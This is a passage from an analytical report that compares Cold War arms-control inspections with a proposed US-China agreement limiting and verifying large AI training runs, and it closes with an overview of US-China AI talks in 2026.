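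| Case | Openness at home | What the state gained | Depth of access | Who resisted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet army exercises, 1986 | Closed, with a new leader | The right to inspect NATO exercises | Troops in the field, but no restricted areas | General Staff, KGB | Wider rules absorbed it from 1991 |
| Semipalatinsk, 1986–88 | Closed, then loosening | Matching access in Nevada | Seismic stations nearby, then one nuclear test | Military | Short experiments |
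| INF Treaty, 1987 | Loosening, no contested elections yet | Removal of American missiles from Europe | Listed missile bases and a factory gate (score 54) | Soviet officers; American agencies worried about their own sites | 13 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987–90 | Loosening, then a partly elected parliament | Progress towards START | A four-hour visit | Officials opposed to demolition | One visit, then demolition |
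| START in Russia, 1994–2009 | Fairly open, then closing | Equal limits and access to American bases | Missile bases, warhead counts, a factory gate (59) | Officials who thought factory monitoring one-sided | 15 years |
| New START, 2011–26 | Closing, then closed | Equal limits and access to American bases | Missile bases and exact warhead counts (57) | Few, until relations collapsed | Nine years of inspections |
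| Biological weapons, 1991–94 | Loosening, then fairly open | Little | Non-military sites only (19 for the convention) | Defence Ministry, Biopreparat | Three years |
| Chinese chemical plants | Closed | Free trade in chemicals, help with Japanese weapons | Declared plants | Not publicly known | Since 1997 |
| Chinese border troops | Closed | Equal limits on its neighbours' forces | Units near the border, but no strategic missiles | Not publicly known | Still running after 20 years |
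| South Africa, 1991–93 | White-minority rule, in transition | An end to isolation | Any site linked to the former bomb programme | Not well documented | Ordinary safeguards continue |
| Iran, 2015 | Closed, with restricted elections | Relief from sanctions | Civilian nuclear plants (49) | Hardliners | About five years |

Reciprocity fits these cases better than openness at home does. Russia kept its military laboratories shut when it was at its freest, and let Americans count its warheads while it was becoming steadily less free. The three highest-scoring treaties gave Moscow and Washington the same rights, and Wan and colleagues conclude that such "political symmetry" mattered more than how dangerous the weapons were. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones.

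### The order of events in Moscow

Political change can mean a new leader under the old rules, a new policy from the people already in power, or a change of regime, which alters the rules themselves, such as who may stand for office or what newspapers may print. The Soviet Union went through all three between 1985 and 1991, and the dates show how much had changed before each decision on inspection.

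| Date | Inspection | Politics at home |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Gorbachev becomes party leader |
| June–July 1986 | The Politburo accepts inspection of army exercises, and the party approves American seismic stations | |
| December 1986 | | Sakharov returns from exile |
| January 1987 | | The Central Committee debates political reform |
| April 1987 | Gorbachev offers Shultz far-reaching missile inspections | |
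| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty | |
| July 1988 | American teams start inspecting missile bases | A party conference has just backed contested elections |
| March 1989 | | Voters take part in the first contested national elections |
| October 1989 | Shevardnadze admits the Krasnoyarsk violation | |
| June 1990 | | A press law abolishes censorship |

The decisions of 1986 came too early for a change of regime to have caused them, and Gorbachev does not seem to have had a plan to liberalise yet. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, say he was not a radical reformer at the start, though he was already committed to stopping the arms race.

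The timing is less helpful for explaining why the Soviet Union opened its missile bases to inspection. Gorbachev began pressing for both political reform and a missile agreement in January 1987, so the dates alone don't show whether one depended on the other.

Closed states let inspectors in before they admitted wrongdoing. The disclosures about the radar, East Germany's SS-23 missiles and the biological weapons programme all followed contested elections or the fall of the old government. A leader had to be able to overrule his generals to show inspectors legal missiles. Governments seem to have admitted wrongdoing only when their leaders could blame their predecessors or had to answer to someone outside the party.

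### New leaders and new ideas

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that an international movement helped to end the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth, who disagree with this school of thought, summarise its reasoning in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) as the claim that a crisis discredits old policies, and experts who have been talking to foreign colleagues supply leaders with new ones.

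Velikhov arranged the seismic stations and the warhead experiment on the *Slava* with American scientists, and Gorbachev listened to him. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, did not believe Reagan's planned missile defence could work. Their scepticism helped to calm Gorbachev's fear of it, which made it easier to drop the condition that was blocking a missile treaty. Early in 1987 Sakharov, newly free, also told an international forum in Moscow that the missiles deserved a separate agreement. But internal documents suggest that Yakovlev's memo about American politics did more than the scientists to settle the matter.

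New people mattered as much as new ideas. According to Hotta, Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience when he became foreign minister, so he drew on his colleagues' views and gave negotiators more freedom. That helps explain how an ambassador could argue against a marshal in front of the Politburo.

Gorbachev used the methods of a closed state to overcome military opposition to his concessions. Savranskaya and Blanton describe how he gave up the SS-23 missile in April 1987 while Marshal Akhromeyev was out of the room. Akhromeyev joined the meeting afterwards, and the next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout. Officers who complained at party meetings were threatened with party discipline. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A month later Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air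 defences to the centre of Moscow, and Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov.

Accepting inspection might have been harder for a freer country. Soviet officers who opposed it had no independent newspaper or opposition party to turn to, and the treaty did not have to get past a hostile parliament. But the same concentration of power would have let a different leader keep the bases closed to inspectors.

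### Decline and Western pressure

Brooks and Wohlforth think scholars who emphasize ideas have underrated the role of the economy. Soviet growth slowed from 1960 and fell sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Defence consumed 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, compared with nearly 8.7 million made in American factories.

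Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from men who disliked where Gorbachev's reforms led. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup of 1991, later said, "We simply lacked the power to oppose" the United States and its allies. Akhromeyev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the country could no longer afford military confrontation. If such men saw the same limits as Gorbachev did, his policy depended less on a change in ideas than Evangelista's school supposes. English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes and neglect others, especially the influence of the reformers around Gorbachev.

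Their own chronology makes the economy a poor explanation for inspection in particular. They say that Gorbachev at first planned to raise military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan, and that his foreign policy became radical only in 1988, once the state's finances were failing. By then he had accepted inspectors at Stockholm and signed the INF Treaty. The Politburo agreed to inspections of army exercises in 1986, when a good harvest lifted growth to 4.1 percent, the highest of his time in power. The budget deficit was 2.4 percent of output that year and 8.8 percent in 1988.

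Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that Gorbachev was looking ahead. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". This explains why he wanted agreements, and perhaps why he would accept inspections to get them, but not why he opened missile bases and kept the biological laboratories shut, since the bases and the laboratories both cost money.

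Western pressure had a similarly mixed record. It brought down the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the private protests over biological weapons achieved little.

### What Moscow got in return

The Soviet Union destroyed more than two missiles for every American one under the INF Treaty, but the missiles were not equally threatening, because the Soviet ones could not reach the United States. Gorbachev described the American Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple" because he believed it could strike the Soviet leadership within minutes. American specialists said it lacked the range and accuracy, but Soviet leaders did not believe them.

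The loss of the SS-23 was also less one-sided than its defenders claimed. According to papers prepared for an October 1987 meeting of the Big Five, cited by Savranskaya and Blanton, a modified version could fly up to 600 kilometres rather than the declared 400, which put it well within the range the treaty banned. The drafters advised against telling the Americans.

A closed state could gain from inspections by learning about the other side. In an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report that Grinevsky told the Politburo that inspections would let the Soviet Union learn important things about American forces. The same motive helps explain why Russia kept New START and why China accepted Russian inspectors along the border. It is also consistent with the case of the biological laboratories, where the United States had nothing comparable to open in return.

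In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and Leonid Brezhnev's government refused. The offer became more attractive once the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, but the talks then stopped until the month Gorbachev took over. The old leadership therefore had only about 16 months, under two dying leaders, to change its position after the missiles arrived, which is too short a period to prove that only Gorbachev could have made the bargain.

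### The transparency–security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why states seldom agree to limit arms, even though an arms race costs both sides more than an agreement would and a state that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors look. Its answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A workable agreement therefore needs checks that are good enough to deter cheating but expose so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than break it and use what it has learned.

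An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can clash. Suppose a state would gain 30 points by arming in secret and lose 20 if caught. At a 60 percent chance of detection, the expected gain (0.4 × 30) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 20), so any lower chance makes cheating worthwhile. Satellites alone detect 20 percent of cheating. Inspections raise that figure, but every extra 10 percentage points also gives the inspecting state military information worth 2 points if the inspected state is open and 5 if it is closed, because a closed state has more secrets left to lose. The inspecting state values the deal at 15 points and will break it if the information is worth more. Reaching 60 percent detection would give it information worth 8 points from an open state, so it would keep the deal, but 20 points from a closed state, so it would break it.

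| Inspected state | Detection by satellite | Information exposed per extra 10 percentage points | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection the state can risk | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20% | 2 | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| Closed | 20% | 5 | 60% | 50% | No |
| Closed, with better satellites overhead | 40% | 5 | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Closed, with instruments that reveal less | 20% | 3 | 60% | 70% | Yes |

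The temptation to cheat also matters. If secret arming were worth 80 points instead of 30, a deal would need 80 percent detection, and only the open state could safely allow that much. If satellites alone caught enough cheating, a deal would not need inspectors, as was the case with the SALT agreements. Coe and Vaynman's actual model has many rounds but the same two limits. In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspection exposed nothing except compliance, however tempting cheating was.

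Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

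Open states also fear what inspectors might see. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because they might show how far its stocks had run down, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1987 American critics called unlimited inspection the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officers into the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

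For the INF Treaty, the model must explain two changes. First, American engineers found ways to check compliance that revealed less. In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ideas on monitoring factory gates, and Sandia built a full-scale test site before the treaty was ready. Second, several agencies in Moscow decided that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated. Akhromeyev warned the Politburo that inspectors would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions and "see all that shame". Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspection had been mainly an attempt to hide such failings. If so, inspection threatened the generals' reputations more than the country's safety, and it could even help Gorbachev find out what his military was doing.

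Here, too, the model is incomplete without the other explanations. An SS-20 base held much the same secrets in 1987 as it had in 1983, but different people were deciding how much those secrets mattered. Coe and Vaynman treat the state as a single player with one estimate of the danger, while the Soviet record shows an argument that one faction won. It would also be circular to infer from a signed treaty that both sides must have thought the risk small. Coe and Vaynman guard against this with documents from the time, but their evidence for Soviet thinking relies heavily on memoirs.

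The model best explains where access stopped. The covers over New START warheads and the sealed canisters at Votkinsk let inspectors check what they had come for and little else. The model is less useful for biological weapons, because a government that is already cheating has a simpler reason to keep inspectors out. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) cites the same trade-off as an obstacle to limits on military AI.

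The four explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Economic strain and the Pershing II gave Moscow reasons to want an agreement, and careful procedures made one safe enough to sign. Those conditions might eventually have persuaded another Soviet leader, but the change of leader best explains why the decisions came in 1986 and 1987.

### South Africa and Iran

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs under white-minority rule. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered engineers to take them apart. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and international inspectors began checking its nuclear material that year. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. After that, inspectors could visit any site connected with them. The first elections open to all South Africans followed in April 1994.

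In South Africa, as in the Soviet Union, a new leader changed the policy before the regime changed, and the government let inspectors in before it admitted what it had done. But the coming transfer of power probably influenced de Klerk more than any expected reform influenced Gorbachev in 1986. A government that expects to hand over power may not want its successors to inherit a bomb. The inspections also carried little military risk, because there were no weapons left for an enemy to find.

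Iran accepted inspection without any such transition. Hassan Rouhani had won the presidency in 2013, but Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, still had the final say when Iran reached its nuclear agreement with six world powers in July 2015. Iran accepted close monitoring of its enrichment plants and other civilian nuclear sites in return for sanctions relief.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the monitoring did not extend to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors could ask to visit any suspicious site, under a procedure that could take 24 days, but they had no routine access to bases. Iran had reason to fear that visits would help an enemy choose targets. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, although that does not prove that information from inspections guided the attacks.

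The agreement began to fail because the open state changed leaders. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran sharply reduced inspectors' access in 2021. Iran's case is therefore good evidence that a closed state can accept intrusive inspection for a material reward. It is weaker evidence that such a state would allow deep access to existing nuclear weapons, because Iran had none.

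### Has the window closed?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a second Uppsala study, is pessimistic. It sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by type of oversight and finds that nearly 40 percent had none. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. It concludes that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that the opportunity for it arose late in the Cold War and has since passed.

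Numbers have fallen, and the end of New START makes the situation worse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problems of verification matter only once rivals are open to a deal, and that the United States and Russia probably are not.

But the 2010s produced two verified agreements by the study's count. One was New START, which Russia signed less than two years after its war with Georgia and which has the second-highest score in *Trust but Quantify*. Counting only new agreements also leaves out older ones that still work, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors were visiting Chinese factories in 2025. The study also lists the SALT agreements among the achievements of the inspection era, although they relied on satellites rather than inspections.

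Trust is the weakest part of the argument. It did grow during the 1980s, and Savranskaya and Blanton think two summits with Reagan made Gorbachev less afraid of the United States, but the Politburo accepted inspectors after only one of them. Iran and the United States hardly trusted each other in 2015, when they agreed to the nuclear deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. An article in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

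Later in their article, Wan and colleagues give a different condition, writing that the most durable inspection systems came when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing about it. This fits the INF Treaty and New START better than trust does. If they are right, two governments that distrust each other could still agree to inspections, provided both fear hidden cheating and neither can detect it from outside.

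## A US–China limit on AI training: what inspectors would need to see

A large AI training run is hard to check from outside because a satellite can photograph the data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. For the most advanced models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Most proposals for an agreement therefore try to limit or monitor compute, the chips' computing power.

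### The proposal

Daley describes one such agreement, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance, and open to monitoring, every training run that used more than a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Both countries could still train larger models, but each would get warning of what the other was building. This would demand less of them than the INF Treaty did, since that treaty banned a whole class of missiles.

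Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it can be made safe. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

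Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would look for undeclared chips using intelligence, power data and challenge inspections. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, and officials would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, American monitors at Votkinsk could not enter the factory. Scher and colleagues suggest introducing the system in stages and concede that it does not yet have the political support it needs.

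*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Four would ban training above a set level of compute, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The example below uses the highest figure, 10<sup>27</sup>, with Daley's milder rule, which requires declaration and checks instead of a ban.

### What 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 percent of that rate. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would then take 2.5 trillion chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each.

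| Length of the run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 965,000 | 965 megawatts |
| 100 days | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 300 days | 96,000 | 96 megawatts |
| About 8 years | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |

The same training run would take fewer chips and less power on newer hardware. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so about 130,000 B200s could finish the run in 100 days on somewhat over 200 megawatts.

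At least one site can probably do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a few weeks. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that total for one month and projects that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, will more than double it by the end of 2026. If GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Colossus 2 could reach 10<sup>27</sup> in about five weeks. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so the same run would take well over a year there. If Horinger is typical of China's largest sites, a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> would at first apply mostly to American companies.

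Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has already crossed that line. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, points out that companies often keep the exact amount of training compute secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. On that trend, somebody would have passed 10<sup>27</sup> around the end of 2025.

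### Checking from outside

The proposed methods differ in how much access the inspected country has to give inspectors. The readiness ratings below mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 mechanisms.

| What the country opens | Methods | What they can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Satellites, trade data | Large sites, and who owns many of the chips | In use |
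| Its records | Chip registers, location checks, cloud billing data | Where the chips should be | Billing data exist; registers need engineering work |
| Its buildings | Visits, cameras, power meters | Whether declared chips are there and running | Ready |
| Evidence of what its chips compute | Monitoring hardware, a jointly trusted data centre | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs research and development |

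Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because their cooling equipment stands out. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above that size. They caution that their figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The 290-megawatt site in the example would be easy to spot. A site at the 10-megawatt detection threshold would need eight years to finish the same training run, and the model would be long out of date by then.

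Satellites would be of little use for checking the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run that size is a thousand times smaller than one of 10<sup>27</sup>, and 290 H100s drawing about 0.3 megawatts could finish it in 100 days. This helps explain why the treaty needs inspectors with wide access. A higher limit would allow more training, but a government could check much more of the other country's compliance without sending anyone there.

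Trade data can help trace the chips because few companies make them or the equipment to produce them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. Customs records are less useful for tracing the Ascend chips that Huawei installs in China, since a finished chip that never leaves the country does not appear in them.

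### Declarations and visits

A chip register would work like the data exchange in the INF Treaty. Each country would list the serial number, owner and location of each of its chips, and a chip at an unlisted site would be evidence of a violation.

Inspectors might be able to check the locations of some chips remotely. A server at a known place sends a coded question to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on keeping each chip's key secret, which is harder when a government has physical control of the chip.

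On-site inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and remote video as intrusive mainly during setup. It suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

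But counting the chips does not show what they are used for. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Power use is a clue, because training draws a lot of electricity for a long time, but other large computing jobs, such as climate simulations, do too. Ansari reports that software using power, network and chip data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. The operators in those cases were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on an operator trying to mislead inspectors.

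### Checking what the chips compute

The most promising approach is to make the operator account for its chips' time. Suppose a data centre runs 300,000 H100s for 100 days, for a total of 30 million chip-days. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations needs 29 million. If the operator can prove that it used 27 million for other work, the remaining 3 million are only about a tenth of what such a run would need. Inspectors could then rule out a run of that size there without knowing what every chip did in every hour.

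The operator would prove its claims by letting someone repeat a small part of the work:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model's weights. It gives inspectors a hash of each copy, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. Inspectors later pick a stretch of the run between two saved copies.
3. The operator sends the first copy, the training data and the program to a data centre that both countries trust.
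4. That data centre checks the files against the hashes, repeats the stretch and compares the result with the second copy. It tells the inspectors whether they match, without showing them the model.

Inspectors would also need to know that the operator had declared all its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that copies and hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter lets the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The inspector can later ask the operator to send the data behind some of the hashes to the trusted data centre. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Random sampling was much weaker at Votkinsk, where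 inspectors could have only eight canisters a year opened.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre unnoticed. Because it would sit at the edge of the data centre, it would not record the computation itself. The design assumes that somebody is watching the building for other connections.

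The trusted data centre may be harder to arrange than the device. American officials would be wary of Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials would be wary of Nvidia's. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions dealt with a similar problem by letting the hosts choose between two identical sets of instruments. Each country might likewise pick chips at random from a shared batch and take some apart. This could reveal crude tampering, but finding a small change in a chip with billions of transistors is much harder than checking a seismometer for tampering.

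Other designs would put a meter on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate already assumes that training can be spread over small sites and that military users will want secrecy, but it depends on a major investment that neither government has promised.

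*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent checks, so that one failure does not ruin the system. Three of the six it proposes depend on people rather than hardware: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on who is willing to talk. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect before he could expose Biopreparat safely. A Chinese engineer would probably face greater risks than an American one, so the same rules might reveal less about Chinese training than about American training. Political openness would therefore directly affect verification.

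### Where the missile comparison fails

Chips are in some ways easier to track than missiles because they come from a few factories, carry serial numbers and use a lot of electricity. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, begins with the monitors at Votkinsk but argues that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with inspectors visiting when something looks wrong.

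That is sensible because a training run may be over before anyone visits. A missile base holds roughly the same missiles from month to month, so a few surprise inspections a year can deter cheating. If Colossus 2 can finish a threshold run in five weeks, an inspector who arrives in the sixth will find the chips running other work. Daley argues that a system which detects a violation only after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

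The permitted and banned items also look alike. The SS-20 and SS-25 caused the same problem, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses these missiles to argue that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. That is true of the danger a model poses, which researchers still have no agreed way to measure. A limit on compute avoids that problem because inspectors would only need to verify how much calculation took place. Repeating part of a training run would serve as the check, as the X-ray scanner did at Votkinsk.

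A compute limit measures danger only indirectly, however, and the link weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that now takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train would take about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training it in 100 days would take about 11,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Models can also become more capable without a new training run, by spending more compute on each answer. The two governments would therefore have to keep revising the threshold, whereas a missile's range stayed the same for as long as the INF Treaty lasted.

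Enforcement would be harder too. Once a crew had blown up an SS-20, the Soviet Union would have needed a factory to replace it. Anyone can copy a trained model quickly, and deleting one copy does not show that no others exist. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to a staffing problem. International arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

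### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better instruments could worsen the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and exposing secrets. The AI tools that detect a forbidden run could also find secrets in compliance data that look harmless. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better tools. The gamma-ray readings from the *Slava* likewise revealed more than the hosts had intended.

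Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government worried about spying would hand over less data, leaving its rival less sure that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country would then demand stricter checks, which would require more access and give the first government even more reason to worry.

Engineers can reply that the right hardware would show whether a country was complying and little else, much as covers over New START warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. A meter that reported a data centre's power use every hour would give a rival 8,760 readings a year to study. The trusted data centre could instead give the rival four answers a year, by reporting every three months only whether the monitored site had enough unexplained chip time for an undeclared training run.

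Daley wants monitoring of this kind, with a way for the inspected country to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. But Daley doubts that anyone has shown such monitoring can work against a determined government, since researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in only six limited tasks. Even with a perfect device, Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

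The engineers' reply still seems to answer much of the objection about spying. A rival can already study satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers without an agreement, so the added risk depends on how much more the compliance data would reveal. Four yes-or-no answers would reveal little, but detailed logs from every chip could reveal a great deal. The political problem is harder to solve with hardware, but governments do not always keep raising their demands. For nine years under New START, the United States accepted inspections that could easily have missed a few extra warheads.

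Daley proposes that scientists from both countries start testing equipment before their governments settle on negotiating positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades. AI verification would have to be ready much sooner. If Harack and colleagues are right that the hardware will take five years, and training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a model that now takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train would need only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> by the time the hardware was ready.

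## Would China accept and keep an AI agreement?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The terms they published do not mention inspectors, data exchange or a limit on training. An agreement like the one Daley describes would go far beyond this, and analysts disagree about whether Beijing would sign one and comply with it.

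### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. This ended a two-year freeze, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials had last met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

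Economic officials have had a bigger part in the new talks. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the US treasury secretary would lead the first round. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai says this is because trade negotiators already had a stable channel, and it expects the talks to lean towards export controls as a result. Economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington in September and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

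| Meeting in 2026 | What American officials announced | What Chinese officials announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, meeting next by November, and an incident channel | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Guardrails, and humans involved in major military decisions | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

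The two governments' accounts of the September agreement are almost identical. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in calling the technology "super intelligence". American officials said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

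The November meeting produced less in writing. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on guardrails but did not describe them. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes the phrase "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, does not mention guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting.

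The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Inspectors could not verify this agreement, just as they could not verify China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

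Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

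### The case that Beijing would cheat

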